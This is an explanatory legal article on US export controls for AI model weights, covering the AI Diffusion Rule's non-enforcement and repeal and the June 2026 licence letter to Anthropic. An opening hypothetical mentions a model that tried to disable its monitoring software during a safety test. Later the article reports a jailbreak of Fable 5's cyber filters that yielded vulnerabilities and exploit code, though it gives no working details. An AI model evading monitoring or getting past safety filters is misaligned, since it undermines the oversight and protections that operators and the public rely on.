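Suppose an employee of a US laboratory emails the EU AI Office a memo about a covered model that tried to disable its monitoring software during a safety test. The memo describes the test, the result and the managers' response but contains no parameters, so 4E091 would not have applied. If the memo counts as technology, it is probably EAR99. Belgium is not under an embargo, the AI Office is not a restricted party, and supervising AI companies is not a prohibited use, so the employee would not have needed a licence in 2025 and would not need one now.

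The result would probably be the same for a regulator in Beijing, since EAR99 items do not need a licence merely because they are going to China. The employee would still have to check that the agency was not a restricted party and had no military-intelligence role, and consider how it was likely to use the memo.

A legitimate purpose alone would not have made it lawful to send controlled content. If the employee had attached some of the model's weights as evidence, 4E091 would have required a licence or an exception even to send them to Brussels. If the memo included a working method of attack, the employee would have to rely on one of the exemptions for security work or on License Exception ACE. Leaving the method out would be simpler, since a regulator can learn that a test failed without being able to repeat the attack.

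### A training recipe to a Chinese company

If the employee sent a former colleague at a Chinese AI company the laboratory's training recipe (the data mix, hyperparameters, code and reinforcement learning design), it might save the company months of work and a great deal of computing power. But 4E091 would not have covered the recipe, because it contains no model weights.

The next check is whether the company is on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US items, in many cases including EAR99 technology. BIS issued a rule extending these restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, a 2026 rule, continued the suspension. While the suspension lasts, a subsidiary is not automatically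 restricted because its parent is listed, but a listed parent is a good reason to ask more questions.

If the company is not restricted, whether the employee needs a licence depends on what he or she knows about the model. Sharing a recipe for a commercial chatbot doesn't require one, but sharing the same recipe does if the former colleague has mentioned that the model is for a military-intelligence agency. The same rule applies whether the employee sends a file or explains the method on a video call. The former colleague may also need a licence if he is a US citizen, because BIS included employment in its warning about support.

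The table shows how the result changes with the content, the recipient and the known purpose. It assumes the information is unpublished and, unless otherwise noted, that the recipient is not a restricted party.

| What the employee sends | Recipient and known purpose | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Memo on a failed safety test | EU AI Office, to supervise the developer | No |
| The memo with some of a covered model's weights | EU AI Office, for the same purpose | Yes while 4E091 applied, unless License Exception AIA was available |
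| Training recipe | Chinese company, for a shopping assistant | No |
| Training recipe | Chinese company on the Entity List, for a shopping assistant | Usually |
| Training recipe | Chinese company, for a military-intelligence agency | Yes |
| Training recipe with designs for an advanced AI chip | Chinese company, for a shopping assistant | Yes, because of the chip designs |
| Training recipe | Iranian company, for any purpose | Yes, because of the embargo |

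Even where the export rules require no licence, the employee may be breaking a confidentiality agreement or trade secret law.

BIS also warned in the policy statement that it may add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if nobody has violated the EAR. If BIS listed the Chinese company a month after the first email, the employee could need a licence to send a corrected version of the same recipe.

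## How the rule was withdrawn: non-enforcement in May 2025 and repeal in November 2026

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office, so the Trump administration had to decide whether to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted public comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies were due to start complying, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Companies and governments argued a great deal about the rule in those four months, but mostly about chips.

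### The dispute over chips

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, criticized the rule the day BIS announced it. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, wrote in a company blog post that the rule would damage American competitiveness without improving security, partly because it covered technology already found in gaming computers. Kharon, a risk-data company, called Nvidia the most notable AI company to speak out. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, which rents out computing power, had warned a week earlier that the rule would give Chinese rivals much of the world market.

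Microsoft's complaint was narrower. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the limits on computing power for countries outside the allied list but keep the security standards for data centres. He feared that countries such as Poland and India would turn to China if they could not count on American supply.

The AI laboratories were more supportive of the rule. In March, OpenAI proposed keeping the country tiers but admitting more countries to the top one. Anthropic supported the rule in a statement on 30 April, and wanted BIS to reduce the computing power that buyers outside the allied countries could get without a licence. It also suggested that countries with secure data centres could obtain more chips through agreements with the US government. These companies buy chips, so they had less to lose than Nvidia if foreign sales fell.

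The European Commission objected that BIS had split the European Union. Ten of its 27 members were on the list of allied countries, and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, faced limits. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, argued that selling advanced chips to the whole Union was in America's interest.

In April a group of Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule because they expected buyers to turn to cheaper Chinese products. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution also thought the rule would undermine US leadership in AI. Lennart Heim of RAND was more sympathetic. He saw the rule as an attempt to use the American lead in chips to shape where and how other countries built AI data centres.

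Much of this depended on whether Chinese companies could soon make enough good chips to sell abroad. If they could, a country that reached its American quota could buy from them, and the United States would lose both the sale and its influence over the data centre. If they couldn't, the country would have to accept American terms. The quotas might also have worked for a few years and then failed as Chinese production grew.

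### Arguments about weights

The United States had never before controlled the export of model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS's main argument for the control, made in the preamble, was that one theft could put a dangerous model permanently in hostile hands.

The law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could make foreign developers comply. After the repeal, Gayed (2026) made a more basic objection in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. He called the control a "classic central-planning overreach" and said it had driven allied governments towards hardware suppliers outside the United States. The complaint about hardware suppliers fits the chip quotas better than the control on weights, since a country that can't get a file of weights has no reason to buy different hardware.

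Objections to the weight control are much harder to find than objections to the quotas, but this is weak evidence that developers were content with it. Probably no released model had passed the training threshold when BIS published the rule, and only a few companies expected to pass it soon. The American ones could have kept weights in their own secure data centres in most countries without a licence. They had little reason to campaign against this part of the rule while the chip makers were attacking all of it.

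The strongest argument against the quotas also applies less well to weights. When Nvidia cannot sell a chip in Brazil, it loses revenue and the buyer may go to a competitor. Developers of closed models sell access, which BIS had not restricted, and rarely sell the weights. A Brazilian bank that wanted to run a model on its own servers could have downloaded an open one, possibly a Chinese one, but it could have done the same without the control.

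### The announcement of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 the administration disclosed that it planned to rescind the rule. A Commerce Department spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", in a statement quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a formal announcement on 13 May. It argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The law firm O'Melveny said these countries were in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

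Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, instructed its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and a replacement rule "in the future", but gave no date for either. It also issued three guidance documents that day, including the policy statement on AI training discussed in the previous section.

BIS did not mention weights in the announcement, and its reasons only partly apply to them. The complaint about second-tier countries applies because BIS used the same list of allies for weights as for chips. The complaint about burdens is weaker. An exporter using License Exception AIA for weights did not have to collect a certification, although the security standards would have been expensive for a data centre that did not already meet them. BIS did not address its own earlier argument about theft.

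The department's announcement exists in two versions. The web page, dated 13 May, uses the verb "announced" for the rescission, while the linked PDF, dated 12 May, uses "initiated". "Initiated" is more accurate, because the department later explained that it had only begun the process of repeal.

### The law after 15 May 2025

A press release cannot amend the Code of Federal Regulations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that the relevant provisions would stay unchanged until BIS published a notice in the Federal Register. From the compliance date of 15 May, companies were therefore legally required to get licences for covered weights, but BIS had promised not to enforce this requirement.

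The rule remained on the books, unenforced, for 18 months. In late 2025 ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025) described it as still in the regulations and confusing exporters. The licence requirement for weights, § 742.6(a)(13), was still in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026. BIS planned to complete the repeal by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but finished seven weeks late.

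In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the department had complied with the Congressional Review Act. Under this law, an agency must send every new rule to both chambers and to GAO before it takes effect, and Congress can then overturn the rule by joint resolution. The department had not sent the May announcement to Congress or GAO.

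The department argued first that the announcement was only a step towards a repeal, and second that it merely told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO accepted part of the first argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026). It agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a final action that Congress could review, but found that the order not to enforce was final because the department had not asked for comments on it or described it as a draft.

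GAO distinguished between using discretion in how to enforce a duty and setting the duty aside. In 2024 it had decided that the Education Department did not need to send Congress a twelve-month promise to spare student borrowers the usual consequences of missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, and interest still accrued. The Commerce Department, however, was acting as though the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed, and had told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO took that as evidence that the policy changed the position of the companies concerned. It listed the licence requirement for model weights among the duties that the department had in effect suspended.

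GAO concluded that the department had to submit the announcement to Congress "before it can take effect", and that the AI Diffusion Rule itself remained legally in force. BIS still did not enforce the rule, and GAO had no power to make it do so.

The decision gave Congress a way to overturn the non-enforcement policy. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress has treated such a printing as a substitute for the agency's own submission. In 2018, Congress overturned an agency action in this way for the first time. A successful resolution would have cancelled the policy and barred BIS from adopting substantially the same one again. But it would have needed President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, so it had little chance.

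Warren's concern was chips. In a July 2026 letter, quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026), she argued that BIS had accidentally disabled a second rule, which required chip factories to presume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless the factory had checked the customer. That rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS did not enforce that requirement, she wrote, a Chinese company could again order chips through an intermediary in a third country, as Huawei had done. Suspending the weight control had no comparable side effect, because BIS had not enforced it before May 2025 and no other rule depended on it in this way.

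### What a promise not to enforce is worth

If a US laboratory had given an Emirati company a copy of a covered model's weights without a licence in July 2025, it would have broken the regulations, because no exception applied to that recipient. BIS's promise not to enforce the rule would have made an investigation very unlikely while the policy lasted, but the transfer would still have been unlawful.

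The government has five years to bring a case, which is the general limit for civil and criminal cases in federal law (*The Legality of Retroactively Enforcing Limitations Periods Extensions*, 2025). In 2024, Congress doubled the limit to ten years for sanctions violations but left it at five for violations of the Export Control Reform Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trade Sanction Statute of Limitations Doubled*, 2024). The government could therefore bring a case against the laboratory until July 2030. A new president takes office in January 2029, so a different administration would have about 18 months to do so.

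A bill summarised in PRIA's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* would extend this period to ten years for export violations. The Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that Congress cannot revive a criminal case after the time limit has expired, but courts have generally allowed it to lengthen a period that is still running. If Congress passed such a law before July 2030 and applied it to earlier conduct, the laboratory could be exposed until 2035.

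BIS did not promise to keep the non-enforcement policy for any length of time, and a later under secretary could have withdrawn it. Kessler's instruction also went only to BIS's enforcement officials. In the announcement, BIS did not mention the Justice Department, which prosecutes export crimes.

A criminal case over the July 2025 transfer would nevertheless have been very weak. Prosecutors would have to prove that the laboratory knew it was acting unlawfully, and the laboratory could show the jury a press release in which BIS, the responsible agency, said it had rescinded the rule. A civil fine is easier to impose, because BIS does not generally have to prove knowledge. The laboratory would argue that punishing it after such an announcement was unfair, but courts recognise only a narrow due-process defence for people who relied on official assurances. That defence works best when an official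 has wrongly told someone that their conduct is legal, and BIS had said only that it would not enforce the rule. Even if the defence failed, the announcement would be a good reason for a small fine. The law firm Pillsbury also thought companies had arguably relied on the press release, but it did not treat this as settling the matter.

A year after announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS read that promise narrowly and confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or the D:5 countries. The 2023 chip controls already required this licence, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had gone too, as the law firm Crowell & Moring describes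 in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) described the 2025 promise as covering only the rule's "new compliance requirements". The original announcement had no such limit. It said Kessler had told officials not to enforce "the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule". An exporter who relied on that wording and sold chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia learned a year later that BIS thought the sale had needed a licence.

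The weight control was less open to this kind of reinterpretation because it did not restate any earlier requirement. But older restrictions still applied to weights. A laboratory that sent them to a Chinese military-intelligence agency could have broken part 744 of the EAR as well as the unenforced rule, and BIS had not promised to stop enforcing part 744.

**Later dealings with the same copy.** Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to use, store, service or transfer an item they know has been, or is about to be, exported in violation of the EAR. An American engineer who maintained the Emirati company's copy in 2026, knowing how it had got there, could therefore have committed a separate violation with its own five-year period. In a July 2025 case against the software company Cadence Design Systems, BIS applied the provision to exports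 that Cadence made after its own lawyers had found warning signs about a customer, according to Miller & Chevalier.

### What a cautious company or employee could do

In May 2026, Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. For many transfers this would have required little extra work. A laboratory that copied weights only to its own data centres in Ireland or Japan mainly had to secure them, which it had good commercial reasons to do anyway. It could then say it had complied, whether or not BIS enforced the rule.

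The advice was harder to follow if the recipient was a company from an unlisted country or the data centre fell short of the standards. The laboratory could keep the weights in the United States and offer the customer an API instead. It could also apply for a licence, but applications faced a presumption of denial, so it might only have received a refusal. If it went ahead without a licence, it would have been wise to record why it had relied on the announcement and to keep the record for at least five years. It would also have had to check its contracts, because a promise to a customer or lender to comply with the EAR covers even provisions that BIS does not enforce.

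An employee who sent weights abroad on the company's instructions faced roughly the same risk as the company, and that risk was small while the policy lasted. For example, showing a covered model to a French summer intern still formally required a licence, but it is hard to imagine any administration bringing a case over it years later.

Someone who leaked weights against the employer's wishes had much less reason to feel safe. BIS had justified its policy by the burden on American companies, and could easily have argued that it never meant to protect someone who was harming an American company. The announcement also did not change trade secret law or stop the government from using its other export powers. The government used those powers in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which the next section discusses.

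### The repeal of 19 November 2026

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in an interim final rule whose main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres that use American chips. In its press release of 15 November, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text.

In the last three sentences of the November 2026 rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that it was formalising the rescission announced in May 2025. BIS did not mention weights in the summary, and it mentioned neither weights nor the AI Diffusion Rule in its press release. This suggests that BIS removed the weight control because it was repealing the old rule, not because it had reassessed the danger of stolen models and found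 it smaller.

BIS rescinded "most" of the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) says, but kept two provisions on chips. Gayed wrote, less accurately, that BIS had rescinded the "entire" rule. The table combines Gayed's list of what BIS removed with Morrison Foerster's account of what it kept.

| Provision | What it did | After the repeal |
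|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Put the weights of the most heavily trained closed models on the control list | Removed |
| Licence requirement for weights in § 742.6 | Required a licence for every country, with the exclusion for permanent employees | Removed |
| § 734.9(l) | Applied US law to weights that developers produced abroad on controlled chips | Removed |
| License Exception AIA and the list of allied countries | Let certain companies receive weights and chips without applying | Removed |
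| Red flag 28 | Told cloud providers to ask foreign customers about exporting models | Removed |
| National quotas | Rationed computing power for most countries | Removed |
| License Exception ACM | Allows certain exports for manufacturing advanced chips | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of § 734.9(h) | Applies US law to certain foreign-made chips, whatever their destination | Kept |

None of the new controls that Morrison Foerster lists applies to weights. The weights of a closed model trained in the United States are now probably EAR99 technology, like a training recipe, so most transfers need no licence. Models that foreign companies train abroad are ordinarily outside US export law again, even if they were trained on chips that are subject to it. The general provisions on deemed exports, publication, encryption and passwords predate the AI Diffusion Rule and did not depend on it, so they still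 apply to other controlled technology.

### Transfers made before the repeal

For chips, BIS did address activity that began before the repeal. It gave some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive under the old terms. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so some operators may face questions about what they did before November 2026.

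The summary comes closest to addressing past transfers of weights when it states that BIS never enforced the rule. That statement describes what BIS did, and neither it nor the repeal waives liability for past violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), a case about wartime limits on meat prices, the Supreme Court held that the government could still prosecute people for breaking a regulation it had since revoked, because the statute behind the regulation remained in force. The Export Control Reform Act also remains in force. On the same reasoning, the laboratory that sent weights to the Emirates in July 2025 could face enforcement until July 2030, and one that did so on 18 November 2026 could face it until November 2031.

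An enforcement case still looks improbable. BIS has disowned the weight control in both a press release and the Federal Register, and a court would want to know why it should punish someone for violating a rule that BIS had not enforced from the first day. The risk is greatest for a transfer that would look bad for other reasons, such as one to a company with military customers. A future administration might then add the old violation to charges under part 744.

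BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and could revise it afterwards. It would have to write a new entry to put weights back on the control list.

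## Controlling a model by letter instead of by rule: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government can restrict a particular model without an entry on the control list. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations at the time, but he relied on other powers. The restriction lasted 18 days. It affected far more people than 4E091 did because Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

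### How an is-informed letter works

In an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Several provisions in part 744 of the EAR allow BIS to send these letters, and each provision concerns a particular risk, such as an item ending up in a nuclear weapons programme or with a foreign military-intelligence agency. The company must comply as soon as it receives the letter.

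Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that public rules often follow. In August 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Six weeks later, BIS published its first general controls on such chips.

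Unlike a listed control, which applies to everyone who exports a certain kind of item, a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling an equivalent product until BIS writes to it too. BIS does not publish the letters, so although employees can look up an ECCN, they may learn of a letter only if their employer mentions it. Employees who know about a letter have to be careful, because the EAR also forbid helping a company break a licence requirement.

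BIS can issue an is-informed letter quickly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, do not have to approve it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the order to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

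Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the very different accounts that officials and Anthropic gave of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws.

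Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", and S&P Global reported no details of that evaluation.

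Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered releases to foreign staff inside the United States. He cited a risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

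Anthropic's engineers with green cards could have kept working on the models, but colleagues on work visas could not.

Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That procedure suits a manufacturer with a few dozen foreign buyers, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. It disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, and left its other models running.

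The shutdown also caused problems in software used by Anthropic's customers. An American company's coding tool might automatically send requests to Fable 5, including some from foreign employees who did not know which model they were using. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to trace such connections and to check that other suppliers were not still routing requests to the two models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

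On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

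Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

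The promise about future models went well beyond the original complaint about one jailbreak. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress quotes that passage and argues that the administration has created a licensing regime anyway. Kessler's testimony supports part of that argument. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory volunteer, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

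### The letter and the rule side by side

The June letter and the AI Diffusion Rule both restricted advanced models, but they overlapped very little.

| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training took 10^26 operations or more | Official finding of a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Items covered | Unpublished weights of any model above the threshold | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
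| Who had to comply | Any exporter, including many foreign developers | Anthropic |
| Hosted access | No new restrictions | Treated as an export to any foreign user |
| Foreign employees | Most permanent employees of companies from listed allied countries needed no licence | Licence needed, with no exemption for permanent staff |
| Exemptions | Published weights; transfers under License Exception AIA | None at first; approved organisations and Anthropic's staff for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
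| Notice and comment | Published, with comments accepted afterwards | None; private, with immediate effect |

The row on hosted access depends on what Lutnick meant by exporting the "models", since Anthropic was not shipping its weights to customers. The company understood him to mean all access by foreign nationals. His second letter supports that reading because it lifted the licence requirement for approved US organisations and their foreign employees, who would have needed an exemption only if using the model counted as an export.

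The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted both API customers and permanent foreign staff in a single sentence. In January 2025, BIS had chosen not to restrict either group.

ECCN 4E091 was still law in June 2026, though commentators generally assumed it was no longer an option. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dated the rescission to May 2025. The entry would have been a poor tool for this purpose anyway, because it did not stop anyone from using a model through an app.

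### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Brazil sends a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and the user receives a few paragraphs of text. The government has to show either that the model has reached the user or that the text is a controlled item.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, begins the government's case with the fact that export controls have always covered intangible technology. On this view, a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability those controls exist to govern. It may also matter little to a victim whether the attacker had the model or only used it. A foreign agency that wants to break into a power company's network needs working attack code, and it can get that from a hosted model without obtaining the weights. Just Security made the same general point in an article on model outputs.

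Commerce could also argue that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. Anthropic would have found this awkward to dispute, because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek were doing this.

BIS, however, has long held that remote use of software is not an export, a position it set out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The opinions were still on its website when the dispute began, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and cloud companies have relied on them for years. In its 2016 rule on definitions, BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

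Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which they mostly can't. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If giving someone a program they could reverse-engineer is not a release, it is hard to see why giving them access to a model they could distill should be, especially since they never receive the model.

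The analogy is good but not perfect. BIS excluded object code through an express exception, but it has written none for hosted models. Distillation is also now a routine industrial method, whereas few people ever reverse engineered a large program. Still, a distilled model is a new set of weights that imitates the original's behaviour, and the user has not learned any of the original's parameters.

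A narrower theory is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. A reply that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool may qualify, and sending it to Brazil would then be an ordinary export. Rozenshtein finds this plausible for dangerous answers, but it doesn't easily justify banning all the rest. A user who asks Fable 5 to check a tenancy agreement receives nothing that the EAR control. The government would have to argue that the filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from other answers, which was in dispute.

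Congress has given some support to the sceptics. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. A court might give this inference less weight, since one chamber can pass a bill merely to remove doubt.

The department's position was much stronger for the weights themselves. BIS had classed weights as technology in 2025, and Harvard Law Review accepts that letting a foreign employee work directly with them probably counts as a release. On that view, the letter validly covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who opened the weight files, but not her Canadian colleague in sales who only typed questions into a chat window. Rozenshtein pointed out that, even where the law was clearest, the requirement could shut out researchers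 the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have called the models "published" under § 734.7, which would have taken them outside the EAR. This argument looks weak because letting the public use a model does not let them obtain its weights or pass them on. Oddly, if Anthropic had posted the weights online for anyone to download, they would ordinarily have stopped being subject to the EAR, and the letter would no longer have controlled them.

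### Did the cited powers fit?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it finds an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

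The case for § 744.22(b) starts with the models' capabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and intelligence services would want such a tool. Mayer Brown, although critical of the letter, thinks the finding of risk had a factual basis in the public record. The government could also defend the worldwide scope, because a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in Singapore, and a requirement limited to users in China might therefore achieve nothing. BIS used similar reasoning in 2025 when it required a licence for weights everywhere.

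But the text is a poor match for an order this broad. The order turned a provision about "specific exports" and a short list of countries into a ban on every foreign person in the world, including a Norwegian accountant and a British engineer at Anthropic's office. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that. Even where there is an unacceptable risk, § 744.22(b) permits BIS to control only an export, reexport or transfer, so it can't settle whether hosted use is one.

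The second power looks better suited to a new technology. The Act expressly provides for interim controls, and telling an individual company that it needs a licence is one way to impose them. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Section 4817 first requires an interagency process, with a chance for public comment, to identify the technologies that need control. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed this process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, why he thought he could bypass it. In their letter, which appears in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them. Kessler's later evidence that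 no interagency review took place makes the first question harder for the department to answer, although he was defending is-informed letters in general.

Commerce could probably have defended a requirement limited to sending the weights abroad or showing them to people from the countries named in § 744.22. To uphold the ban on ordinary use by every foreigner, a court would have had to accept a new meaning of "export" and read the cited powers very broadly.

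No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future challenger would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because the Act exempts export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

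The government might have done no better under sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is less tied to the idea of an export, since the Treasury Department has already used it to restrict certain cloud services for Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a developer or customer could argue that this exemption covers a model and its answers.

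### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people get permission before they speak. If sharing weights is speech, a licence requirement comes close to the kind of advance censorship that American courts distrust most.

The argument draws on a case from the 1990s, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing scheme unconstitutional. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Other courts have since accepted that source code can be speech. Lawfare recounts that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla relied on these cases when they warned the Commerce Department that controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional.

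Another Lawfare essay goes further and argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The Cato Institute applied this idea to the June order, arguing that models reflect their developers' views and choices and that Lutnick had silenced two models without a public explanation.

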